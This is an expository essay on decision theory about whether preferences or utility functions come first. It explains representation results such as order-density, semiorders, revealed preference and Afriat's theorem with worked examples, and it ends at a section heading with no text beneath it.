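# Utility Functions and Preferences: Which Explains Which?

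## What are preferences and utility functions, and what would make one prior?

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind the choices of an agent, usually a person. These choices can be as small as taking the bus rather than a taxi or as large as whether to push for a major social change. The theory's two main concepts are preferences and utility functions. A preference is an agent's comparison of two options. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use both concepts but disagree about which comes first. Some think the numbers are only a compact way of writing down the preferences. Others think the numbers measure something in the agent's mind, such as how strongly she desires each option, and that her preferences come from what the numbers measure.

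### The definitions

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B (in symbols, A ≽ B) when A is at least as good as B by her lights. Two further relations follow from it:

- She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- She is indifferent between A and B (A ~ B) when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

One could equally start from strict preference and indifference and define weak preference in terms of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), logicians usually start from weak preference for convenience. The entry also distinguishes preference from related notions. A preference is an evaluation, so the belief that tea contains caffeine is not one. It belongs to somebody, whereas the claim that tea is better than coffee does not refer to anyone. It is also comparative, so merely liking tea is not a preference.

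Such comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options: A ≽ B, or B ≽ A, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example that casts doubt on this condition. An agent may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent has compared the options and found each at least as good as the other.

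Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences can violate this when differences are too small to notice. Suppose there is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last. Somebody who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between each cup and the next. If her preferences were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the thousandth, but she may strictly prefer the first.

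An agent who meets both conditions has a preference ordering. Whether rationality requires either condition is disputed, but with finitely many options, a utility function for her preferences exists exactly when both hold. Infinite sets of options may need further conditions.

A utility function u represents an agent's preferences when, for any options A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≽ B. The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A fails, which happens exactly when u(A) > u(B). The agent is indifferent when both hold, which happens exactly when u(A) = u(B).

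Suppose that Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Here are two functions on her three drinks:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| v | 100 | 5 | 0 |

There are three pairs to check (tea and coffee, coffee and water, tea and water), and in each pair both functions give the higher number to the drink Nora prefers. So both represent her preferences, and they carry exactly the same information about her. The gap between tea and coffee is 1 in the first function and 95 in v, but both gaps reflect only the fact that she prefers tea to coffee. The larger gap in v doesn't show that she is wild about tea and hardly cares whether she gets coffee or water. Any other numbers in the same order would represent her preferences equally well.

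Ordinal utility represents only the ranking of options. In cardinal utility, the ratios of differences between utilities are also meaningful. Constructing it requires more information than Nora has given, usually preferences among gambles, which expected utility theory studies.

The word "maximise" can also mislead. If u represents Nora's preferences, she always prefers the option with the greater u, and people will say that she maximises utility. On the definition just given, this only restates that she has those preferences. The same would be true of a miser or a saint whose preferences formed an ordering, and it does not imply that any of them has utility as a goal.

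### One sentence, two readings

If Nora's utility function only represents her preferences, then her preferences are prior, because they must exist for the function to represent them. People often ask whether a utility function merely represents preferences or whether preferences are prior to utility, but these are the same view. The alternative is that utilities exist first, as facts about Nora, and explain why she prefers what she prefers.

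Both camps can accept that an agent prefers A to B if and only if A has the greater utility for her. This biconditional cannot settle which side explains the other, because it runs in both directions. For example, one runner has a lower place number than another if and only if she finished ahead of him. The place numbers only record the order of finishing, and no hidden quantity behind them explains why she won. Similarly, one parcel is heavier than another if and only if it tips the scales when the two are weighed against each other. Here the explanation starts with the weight, which the parcel had before it was weighed and which makes the scales tip.

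Constructivism is the view that utilities are like place numbers. On this view, preferences are basic, and the utility function is a way to describe their pattern. Realism is the view that utilities are like weights. On this view, they are psychological facts, such as strengths of desire, that help to explain preferences and do not reduce to them.

In the drinks example, a constructivist who has only Nora's ranking to go on thinks it makes no sense to ask whether u or v is the correct function. A realist thinks the question may well have an answer. If Nora's desire for tea is much stronger than her desire for coffee, then v is closer to the truth than u, although no choice between two drinks would ever show it. So the realist has to explain what quantity utility measures and how anyone could find out about it. The constructivist doesn't have to explain this, but he cannot cite Nora's utilities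 as the reason for her preferences.

In *Decision Theory*, Buchak splits the dispute into two questions. The first is whether preferences define the utility function or only let us discover it. The second is whether the function corresponds to anything psychologically real. The realists described above answer "discover" to the first question and also think utility is real. Those who answer "define" may be what Buchak calls formalists, who think utility refers to no real entity, or functionalists, who think utility is a real state of mind and that its role in preferences is at least part of what makes it that state. Functionalists, whose position is popular, agree with constructivists on the first question and with realists on the second. The philosopher Wedgwood, who himself uses "utility" for a measure of preferences, quotes Buchak's earlier statement of the full realist position, that "preferences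 are merely a way to discover an agent's utility function".

### Four kinds of priority

"Prior" is a loose word as well. It covers at least four relations, and arguments about utility tend to slide from one to another.

One notion is prior to the other in definition if we need it to say what the other is. The American economist Irving Fisher plainly put preference first in his 1891 doctoral thesis, *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*. He defined one quantity of goods as having more utility than another, for a given person at a given time, if that person prefers it. To say that two pounds of sugar and ten yards of calico have equal utility for someone means only that he prizes them equally. Fisher compared desire with the tip of the scales, which tests whether two weights are equal. The comparison is slightly awkward for him, because most people think scales measure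 a weight that a parcel has whether or not anyone weighs it.

Priority in evidence is a different kind of priority. We can discover an effect before its cause, as when we see smoke before we see the fire. The English economist William Stanley Jevons treated choice in this way. In *Brief Account of a General Mathematical Theory of Political Economy* (1866), he wrote that when somebody picks one course over another, the choice proves that he expects it to bring the greater balance of pleasure. Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly. In a passage that *Economic essays* reproduces, he concluded that we must estimate their amounts from their effects, which for an economist means from buying, selling, working and resting.

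One thing is causally prior to another if it brings the other about. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List give an example in which a preference and a belief together produce an action: Franz left his office for Starbucks because he had a preference to drink coffee and believed that there was coffee at Starbucks and none in the office. The example leaves open whether a desire of a certain strength produced the preference. Jevons would have traced the action further back, to pleasure and pain, which he called the great springs of human action. The economist John Harsanyi thought that the causal order often runs the other way, from desire to pleasure. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he observed that we are pleased when our team wins because we already wanted it to win.

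The last kind is priority in justification. One of the two is prior in this sense if we can cite it as a reason why the other is as it should be. In an example from Harsanyi, Ron has a type of pneumonia that medicine A treats best. He wrongly thinks that B is best, so he prefers B. But he has reason to prefer A, because of the value he puts on getting well and the medical facts. Here his ranking of the two medicines needs justification from that value and those facts, and it can be mistaken.

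What justifies an actual preference need not be a utility in the realist's sense. The final standard may still be a preference of some kind. Harsanyi, for example, corrected Ron's preferences by appeal to the ones Ron would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. He called these informed preferences, and he wanted ethics and welfare economics to define a person's utility function by them.

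A person can consistently hold one of these priorities and deny another. Jevons put pleasure first in causation and choice first in evidence. A functionalist puts preference first in definition, at least partly, but still takes utility to be a real state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) separate definition from justification when they criticize representation theorems, the proofs that preferences of a certain pattern can be written as utilities (and often degrees of belief) of a certain kind. Philosophers have used these theorems both to say what utilities are and to justify rules of rationality, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither. Someone who accepted both criticisms could still treat preferences as good evidence of what a person desires.

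This affects which arguments are relevant. "We only learn about utilities from preferences" is a claim about evidence, and a realist can accept it without abandoning realism, just as a physicist can accept that we learn about weight from scales. Similarly, proof that strong desires cause preferences would not refute an economist who had merely stipulated that "utility" means an index of preference. The economist could accept the finding but would want another name for what the psychologists had found.

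The four kinds are not fully independent, however. If Nora's utility function is only a summary of her preferences, it cannot also cause them, just as a results sheet cannot cause the outcome of the race it records. A strict constructivist about definition must therefore also deny that utility causes preferences, at least in his own sense of "utility". It is less clear whether the functionalist can avoid this conclusion. To do so, she needs the state that plays the role to be something more than the pattern of preferences it helps to produce.

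### How "utility" changed its meaning

The word "utility" causes some of the confusion. In plain English it means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces its technical use to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who narrowed it to one sort of usefulness: an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. Utility in this sense is a property of objects. A coat, for example, has utility because it keeps people warm.

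Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics, accepting it on the condition that the person's own will or inclination was the sole criterion of what was useful to him. This proviso already points towards later developments, but Jevons was a hedonist about what lay behind the will. In *The theory of political economy*, he described the problem of economics as maximising pleasure. His 1866 sketch had treated pleasure as a true quantity with an intensity and a duration, so the amount of feeling was the area under the curve of intensity against time. The utility of an object corresponded to the pleasure it produced. Each further portion usually added less, and this happened sooner with dry bread than with wine.

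According to Broome, the word "utility" changed meaning after Jevons. A coat's utility had been its tendency to do somebody good, but the word came to mean the good the coat did that person.

Fisher wanted to keep economics out of questions about pleasure altogether. If utility is pleasure, he pointed out, then the last dollar's worth of sugar gives a man the same quantity of pleasurable feeling as the last dollar's worth of dentistry. That may be acceptable as an empty definition, but Fisher warned against mistaking it for a discovery about feelings. He left it to psychology to determine whether people always desire things for the pleasure in them or sometimes out of duty or fear. He thought economics needed only one postulate: "Each individual acts as he desires."

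Fisher also disliked the word "utility", which he called the heritage of Bentham, and he thought "desirability" would mislead less. A quarter of a century later he had turned against "desirability" too, because it suggests what people ought to desire and so obliges the economist to call whiskey desirable. Fisher (1918), in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used to Denote?*, proposed "wantability", with the "wantab" as its unit. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already coined "ophelimity" for the same purpose, but neither term caught on.

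Fisher based his definition on preference but still hoped to measure statistically how much people want things, as the "wantab" shows. Pareto was more sceptical. He argued that social scientists should confine themselves to what a person considers better or worse, since nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure. In the 1930s the British economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and tried to remove cardinal utility from economics entirely. According to Harsanyi, economists now explain behaviour by preferences and keep the utility function as a convenient mathematical representation, and they could restate their whole theory without it, though less conveniently.

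In *Preferences*, Guala counts this as the first of two steps. It replaced pleasure with an index of preferences and became central to modern microeconomics. The second step, which economists associate with Paul Samuelson, was the attempt to reduce preferences to observed choices, and it proved much more troublesome. Hicks and Allen had not taken the second step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they still regarded preferences as evaluations in people's minds.

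This history supports constructivism less than one might expect. Pareto's argument starts from evidence, that nobody can measure the quantity, and ends with a rule about which notions a science should use. It does not show that the quantity does not exist, or that it plays no part in causing preferences.

Harsanyi's own argument against hedonism is stronger but narrower. He argued that people want things outside their own minds. They want real success rather than the illusion of it, and parents make sacrifices for their children's happiness rather than their own. His examples are persuasive, and if he is right, utility is not an amount of one's own pleasure. But a realist who takes utility to be strength of desire can accept all of this, since a parent may very strongly desire a child's happiness. Economists dropped hedonism and realism at about the same time, so it is easy to assume that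 the same arguments refuted both.

### Utility and a person's good

The older meaning is still in use. Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use "utility" for two different things. In the theory of consumers, markets and games, utility is by definition the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In welfare economics, which aims to judge how good a state of affairs is, economists write the value of a society as a function of its members' utilities, W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), and there a person's utility stands for her wellbeing. The first definition does not imply that utility stands for wellbeing.

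Harsanyi's example of parents shows how much what a person prefers can differ from what is good for her. Suppose that a mother gives up a career she loves so that her son can get treatment abroad, and that she strictly prefers doing so. Any function that represents her preferences gives the sacrifice the higher number, but the sacrifice may well not be better *for her*. An economist who uses "utility" for both preference and welfare will tend to read the higher number as a benefit to the mother and overlook what she gave up.

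Broome thinks that the ambiguity encourages economists to assume that a thing is better for a person if and only if she prefers it. That assumption needs a defence, such as the claim that a person's good consists in getting what she prefers, or that people form their preferences by asking what is good for them. One of Broome's examples of arguing without such a defence is Harsanyi, who claimed in 1975 that a utility function derived from choices under risk shows how much subjective importance a person gives to her goals, "as its name shows". Broome replies that the name is no evidence of this, because economists had given the word a technical definition that doesn't mention importance. He grants that Harsanyi had a much better argument but chose not to rely on it.

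In 1991, when few philosophers used "utility" to mean a person's good, Broome first objected to the usage. Many have since adopted it. He proposes keeping "utility" as a technical term for the representation of preferences, since English already has "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit" for the other sense. A realist who uses "utility" for strength of desire adds a third sense, and could likewise just write "strength of desire", which is longer but is unlikely to be mistaken for a summary of choices or a measure of how well someone's life is going.

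## When can preferences or choices be represented by a utility function?

A utility function u can represent preferences only if they are complete and transitive, because the ordering of real numbers is both. For any options A and B, either u(A) ≥ u(B) or u(B) ≥ u(A), so the agent weakly prefers one to the other. If u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(C), then u(A) ≥ u(C), so an agent who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. Whether completeness and transitivity are also sufficient depends on how many options there are.

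### Options on a list

If there are finitely many options, complete and transitive preferences can always be represented by a utility function. Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, builds the function by adding one option at a time. If the agent is indifferent between the new option and an earlier one, the new option gets the same number. If she prefers it to all the earlier options, it gets one more than the highest number, and if she ranks it below all of them, it gets one less than the lowest. Otherwise, it gets the number halfway between those of the options ranked just above and just below it, which works because there is always another number between two different numbers.

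The same holds for a countable set, which is one whose members fit on a list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, even if the list never ends. The whole numbers are countable, and so are the fractions. Here a single formula gives every option its utility:

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which x ≻ xₙ

The first option on the list has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. An option's utility is the total weight of the options ranked strictly below it. The weights add up to at most 1, so this total is always finite.

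To see that u represents the preferences, suppose first that x ≽ y. By transitivity, everything strictly below y is also strictly below x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Now suppose that x ≻ y, and let m be y's place on the list. Since y is strictly below x but not strictly below itself, u(x) is greater than u(y) by at least 2⁻ᵐ. These cases cover every pair because the preferences are complete.

The resulting numbers mean little, because the gaps between them depend on the order in which we list the options. Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. If we list her drinks as tea, coffee, water, then water gets 0, coffee gets 1/8 and tea gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The gap between tea and coffee is twice the gap between coffee and water. If we list them as water, coffee, tea, then water gets 0, coffee gets 1/2 and tea gets 3/4. The gap between tea and coffee is now half the gap between coffee and water,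 although Nora's preferences are the same.

If u represents an agent's preferences, then v also represents them if and only if v = T(u) for some strictly increasing function T, meaning one that gives greater outputs for greater inputs. T only has to be defined on the values that u takes. To see why such a T exists when both functions represent the preferences, note that the agent is indifferent between options with equal u, so those options also have equal v. We can therefore define T by sending each value of u to the matching value of v. T is strictly increasing because u and v put the options in the same order.

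This rules out some claims that sound meaningful. Dean notes that it is pointless to test whether one snack has twice the utility of another, because some functions that fit the choices make this true and others make it false. Jevons's claim that each further portion of bread adds less utility has the same problem if utility is ordinal. If someone always prefers more loaves to fewer, then √k, k and k² all represent her preferences over numbers of loaves k. Each further loaf adds less utility under the first function, the same amount under the second and more under the third. Preferences among gambles can narrow down the possible functions further if they satisfy the additional axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, but a ranking of loaves cannot.

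### When the options outrun the list

In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor proved that any list of the real numbers between 0 and 1, even an infinite one, leaves some out. Theorists usually let quantities of goods, money and time vary continuously, so the options can't all be listed either, and completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function can represent the preferences.

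The standard counterexample is a lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose a climber ranks ropes by strength and looks at colour only to break ties, so no colour can make up for even the slightest loss of strength. Each rope has a strength r and a colour score s, both real numbers from 0 to 1, and the possible ropes fill a unit square. She strictly prefers the rope (r, s) to the rope (r′, s′) if r > r′, or if r = r′ and s > s′. Her ranking is complete and transitive.

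Suppose that a utility function u represented this ranking. For any strength r, the climber prefers the best-coloured rope of that strength to the worst-coloured, so u(r, 1) > u(r, 0), and there is an interval of numbers between the two utilities. If r′ is a greater strength, she prefers even the worst-coloured rope of strength r′ to the best-coloured rope of strength r, so u(r′, 0) > u(r, 1). The interval for r′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for r, and no two intervals overlap.

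Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction). Picking one from each interval matches every strength between 0 and 1 with a different rational number. But the rational numbers can be put in a list, so the real numbers between 0 and 1 could be too, which is impossible. Therefore no such u exists.

The dictionary-style rule causes the problem only because there are so many kinds of rope. If the shop measured strength and colour in whole percentages, there would be 101 × 101 = 10,201 kinds, and u = 101r + s would represent her ranking. One extra point of strength would add 101, while colour could add at most 100.

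The problem can also arise when options differ in only one attribute. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and breaks ties in favour of the positive number. Then 0.3 comes immediately above −0.3, with nothing in between, and the same is true of uncountably many other pairs. Each pair needs its own gap in the utility scale, which is again more gaps than the real numbers can hold. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises a finance textbook by Fama and Miller for treating completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function over bundles of goods in any real quantities. He points out that they are not sufficient even when there is only one good.

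These rankings lack a property called order-density. A preference ordering has this property if there is a countable set Z of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z lies weakly between them (x ≽ z ≽ y). A preference ordering can be represented by a real-valued utility function if and only if it is order-dense in this sense.

Half of the proof adapts the formula for countable sets. If the members of Z are listed as z₁, z₂, …, then u(x) is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every zₙ strictly below x, minus the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every zₙ strictly above x. If x ≽ y, every zₙ below y is also below x, and every zₙ above x is also above y, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. The agent cannot be indifferent between z and both options, because she would then be indifferent between x and y. So either x ≻ z, and z adds to u(x) but not to u(y), or z ≻ y, and z subtracts from u(y) but not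 from u(x). In both cases u(x) > u(y).

For the other half, suppose a utility function exists. For each pair of rational numbers, pick one option with a utility between them, if there is one. Where the utility scale has a gap between two options, add an option from each end of the gap. Gaps cannot overlap and each contains a rational number, so there are only countably many. All these options form the set Z.

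Fishburn admits that order-density "does not have a simple, intuitive interpretation". Economists often assume continuity instead, according to Fishburn's *Ordinal measurement* (1996). Preferences are continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, the agent strictly prefers every option close enough to x to every option close enough to y. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that every continuous preference ordering over bundles of goods can be represented by a continuous utility function, which gives nearby bundles nearby utilities. His theorem applies more generally to any topological space with a countable base, meaning a countable collection of open sets from which all the others can be built. The mathematician Samuel Eilenberg had proved a similar theorem in 1941. *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* describes it as a theorem about spaces that are connected,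 or all in one piece, and have a countable dense subset.

A short proof in Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* uses continuity to obtain Z when the set of bundles is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Suppose that x ≻ y but no bundle lies strictly between them in preference. The midpoint of the line from x to y must then be at least as good as x or no better than y, so it can replace x or y respectively. Repeating this step makes the two ends converge to a single bundle. By continuity, this bundle is both at least as good as x and no better than y, which contradicts x ≻ y. So some bundle always lies strictly between x and y, and by continuity so does one whose quantities are all rational. The bundles with rational quantities are countable, so they can serve as Z.

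The climber's preferences are not continuous. She prefers a rope of strength 0.5 in the best colour to one of the same strength in the worst colour, but any increase in the second rope's strength, however small, reverses her preference. However, preferences need not be continuous to be represented by a utility function. A tenant who cares only about whether she can pay her rent of £800 has discontinuous preferences over sums of money, since even £799.99 is no better for her than nothing. A utility function that assigns 1 to £800 or more and 0 to anything less still represents her preferences.

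### Gaps in preference

So far the agent could compare any two options. Suppose now that Nora has two job offers, one teaching in Leeds and one at a museum in Lisbon, and after thinking hard about both she prefers neither. The school then offers her another £500 a year, and she strictly prefers Leeds with the raise to Leeds without it. If she was indifferent between the original jobs, transitivity implies that she now prefers Leeds with the raise to Lisbon. But she may reasonably still have no preference between those two. In that case she was not indifferent between the original jobs, and her preferences are incomplete.

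The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang made this small-improvement argument well known. Chang thinks such jobs are comparable and calls them "on a par", but parity in her sense is neither preference nor indifference, so completeness as defined here still fails. Another reply is that Nora has a preference she has not yet discovered. This is surely true of some people with two job offers, but it is harder to believe of someone who has all the facts, has considered them for months and would not regard a coin toss as a mistake.

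Fishburn lists several reasons why someone might prefer neither of two options: she may find them equally good, be unsure of her preference, or be unable to compare them. He uses "indifference" for all of these, but here it applies only when she finds them equally good.

No single utility function can represent preferences with gaps, since any function gives Lisbon some number and so places it above, below or level with Leeds. A function can still give the higher number to the option Nora prefers whenever she has a strict preference. Fishburn proves that such a function exists for any countable set of options as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she never strictly prefers an option to itself. But we cannot recover her preferences from this function, because it also ranks options she never compared.

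A set of utility functions avoids this. Here are two functions for Nora's jobs:

| | Leeds | Leeds with the raise | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| u₂ | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The rule is that A ≽ B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. Both functions put Leeds with the raise above Leeds without it, so Nora prefers Leeds with the raise. One function puts Lisbon above both versions of Leeds and the other puts it below both, so she has no preference between Lisbon and either version of Leeds.

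With countably many options, any weak preference relation that is transitive, and on which every option is at least as good as itself, can be represented by a set of utility functions. The reason goes back to a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930: if a transitive relation has gaps, meaning pairs of options it doesn't compare, one can always fill them without creating a cycle, and can fill any particular gap in either direction. Each way of filling all the gaps gives a preference ordering that has a utility function. Together, these functions agree on exactly the comparisons the agent started with.

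According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in allowing rational preferences to have gaps, as long as one could fill them without breaking any other requirement of rationality.

### Differences too small to notice

Another possible explanation for Nora's two jobs, besides gaps, is that £500 is too small a difference to notice in a comparison with something as different as Lisbon. The cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar, raised the same difficulty. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, observe that the usual theory of preference implies that people can tell options apart almost perfectly, which nobody can.

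The psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, offered a theory without that implication. In its simplest form, each option has a utility, but the agent strictly prefers A to B only if A's utility is greater by more than a fixed threshold:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B) + 1

Suppose the coffee drinker dislikes sugar and can tell two cups apart only when they differ by more than 100 grains. A cup with k grains has utility −k/100. She has no preference between 0 grains and 100, or between 100 and 200, but she strictly prefers 0 grains to 200.

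Luce called preferences with this structure semiorders. No option in a semiorder is strictly preferable to itself, and two further conditions hold:

- **Cross condition:** if A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.
- **Chain condition:** if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for every option D, either A ≻ D or D ≻ C.

The chain condition follows from the threshold formula. If A is more than one threshold above B, and B is more than one above C, then A is more than two above C, so D cannot be within one threshold of both A and C. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for finitely many options, any preferences that meet all these conditions can be represented by a utility function with a fixed threshold.

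These conditions let us test whether thresholds explain Nora's hesitation. Her case so far fits a threshold, with utilities of 0 for Leeds, 1.5 for Leeds with the raise, and 0.75 for Lisbon. But suppose the museum also offers £500 more. Nora strictly prefers each job with the raise to the same job without it, and she still has no preference between any Leeds offer and any Lisbon offer. The cross condition requires her to prefer Leeds with the raise to plain Lisbon, or Lisbon with the raise to plain Leeds. She has neither preference, so no threshold on a single scale can describe her preferences, though a set of utility functions still can.

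The threshold can vary. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* cites Weber's law of 1834, according to which the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is proportional to its starting level. If somebody needs 10 per cent more sugar to notice a change, her threshold in grains grows with the amount of sugar, but it is constant on a logarithmic scale. Some options may also be vaguer than others. Fishburn therefore gives each option an interval of numbers, and the agent strictly prefers A to B when A's interval lies entirely above B's. He calls such preferences interval orders. They must satisfy the cross condition but can break the chain condition. For example, a job that Nora knows little about may have an interval wide enough to overlap with those of three Leeds salaries, even though she strictly prefers each salary to the one below it.

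Fishburn thinks that even the cross condition can fail when a person's preference has a peak. Someone who likes about 1,000 grains of sugar in her coffee may rank cups finely when they all have too little sugar, or all have too much, but be unsure how to compare a cup that is too bitter with one that is too sweet. This resembles Nora's problem with Leeds and Lisbon.

In Luce's theory, a person's preferences can rank two options even when she has no preference between them. The coffee drinker has no preference between cups with 0 grains and 1 grain, or between cups with 1 grain and 101. But she strictly prefers the cup with 0 grains to the one with 101, so her preferences about this third cup place 0 grains above 1. Fishburn proves that comparisons of this kind always recover a full ranking from a semiorder. The sizes of the utility differences also matter, not just the order of the utilities.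 If we doubled every utility and left the threshold at 1, the function would wrongly imply that she notices a difference of 51 grains.

### From choices to preferences

Suppose we have a record of an agent's choices but don't know her preferences. We can still ask whether some utility function exists such that she always chose an option with the highest utility available. Whether choosing an option is the same as preferring it is a separate question.

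Call a set of available options a menu, and let C(A) be the set of options the agent is willing to choose from the menu A. It may contain more than one option if she would be happy with any of them, but it is never empty. Two conditions, which the economist Amartya Sen called alpha and beta, do most of the work:

- **Alpha:** if an agent chooses x from a menu, she also chooses x from any smaller menu that still contains it.
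- **Beta:** if she chooses both x and y from a menu, and chooses y from a larger menu that contains the first, then she also chooses x from the larger menu.

Choosing the fastest runner satisfies both alpha and beta. Alpha holds because the fastest runner in a school is also the fastest in her class. Beta holds because if two girls tie for fastest in their class and one of them is fastest in the school, so is the other. Nora would violate alpha if she chose tea when offered tea, coffee and water, but only coffee when offered tea and coffee.

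Dean proves that if we know an agent's choices from every menu of a finite set, some utility function fits them all if and only if they satisfy alpha and beta. The proof first defines preferences from her choices between pairs, with x ≽ y when she chooses x from {x, y}, possibly along with y. This relation is complete because she always chooses something. To show that it is transitive, the proof supposes that x ≽ y and y ≽ z but that she does not choose x from {x, z}, and then considers what she could choose from {x, y, z}.

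- She cannot choose x, because by alpha she would then choose x from {x, z}.
- If she chooses y, then by alpha she chooses y from {x, y}. She also chooses x from that pair, so by beta she chooses x from all three, which we have just ruled out.
- If she chooses z, the same reasoning about {y, z} shows that she also chooses y from all three, which we have ruled out too.

She would have to choose nothing, which is impossible because C is never empty, so the relation is transitive. A similar argument from alpha and beta shows that she always chooses whatever ranks highest on the menu. Any preference ordering over a finite set of options has a utility function.

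In practice we never see choices from every menu. Ten options make 1,023 menus and twenty make more than a million. With fewer data, alpha and beta can hold simply because we haven't seen choices from the menus that could violate them. Suppose we see somebody choose only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z} and only z from {x, z}, and we see no other choices. These choices can't violate alpha or beta, because none of the menus contains another. But no utility function can represent them, because it would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x).

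The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such cycles. An option x is *directly revealed preferred* to y if the agent chose x when y was available, and *revealed preferred* to y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y. It is *strictly revealed preferred* to y if she chose x when y was available and did not choose y. Under GARP, if x is revealed preferred to y, then y cannot be strictly revealed preferred to x. Dean shows that choices from any collection of menus fit some complete and transitive preference relation if they satisfy GARP. The proof again uses Szpilrajn's theorem, here to fill in the comparisons the agent never had to make.

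### Afriat's theorem

Purchase records show which bundle a person bought, but not which others she would have been equally happy to buy. If she may have been indifferent among everything she could afford, then any purchases fit a utility function that gives every bundle the same number. To learn anything from the records, we have to assume that she prefers more to less.

Let pᵢ be the prices on occasion i and xᵢ the bundle she bought. The cost of bundle xⱼ at those prices is pᵢ·xⱼ, the sum of each price times the quantity of that good. If pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, she could have afforded xⱼ when she bought xᵢ, so xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ. If xⱼ was strictly cheaper, she could have bought xⱼ and a little more of everything. She chose xᵢ over that better bundle, so she must strictly prefer xᵢ to xⱼ.

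The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for any finite record of purchases at positive prices, these statements are equivalent:

1. Some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good fits all the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for all i and j, uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).
4. Some utility function that is continuous and concave, and rises with the quantity of every good, fits all the purchases.

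Each inequality in the third statement limits how good xⱼ can be, given what the shopper chose on occasion i. The number uᵢ is the utility of the bundle xᵢ, and λᵢ converts money into utility on that occasion. If xⱼ was cheaper than xᵢ, the bracket is negative, so xⱼ must have the lower utility. If xⱼ was more expensive, it may have a higher utility, up to a limit.

Once we have the numbers, we can write down a utility function for every bundle x, including those she never bought:

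u(x) = the smallest, over all i, of uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ)

For the bundle xⱼ, the term for occasion j is uⱼ, and by the inequalities no other term is smaller, so u(xⱼ) = uⱼ. Any other bundle she could have afforded on occasion j cost no more than xⱼ, so its term for that occasion is at most uⱼ, and so is its utility. Therefore, on every occasion she bought a bundle with the highest utility she could afford.

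No such function exists for the following choices. One week, apples cost 1 a kilo and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys one kilo of apples and two of pears, the bundle (1, 2). The next week, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys (2, 1).

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | (1, 2) |
| Prices (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | (2, 1) |

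Each week she spent 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4. So each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The inequalities have no solution either. If the bundles have utilities u₁ and u₂, the first week gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and the second gives u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Her two purchases can't both have come from one unchanging set of preferences in which more fruit is always better. She isn't necessarily irrational, since she may have stopped liking pears, or had a guest in the second week who loves apples.

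If the two purchases are swapped, she buys more of the cheaper fruit each week. She spends 4 each time and could not have afforded the other bundle, which would have cost 5, so her choices satisfy GARP. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the inequalities hold if u₁ and u₂ are equal, or if either is greater by a half. So a utility function exists, but her purchases don't determine which of the two bundles she prefers.

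Afriat's theorem also shows that we cannot infer some properties of preferences from purchase data. If some utility function on which more is better fits a finite record of purchases, then a concave one does too. A concave function never ranks two bundles both above a mixture of them. So no finite record of what someone buys at fixed prices could prove that she prefers both all apples and all pears to a mixture.

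### Coherent preferences without a utility function

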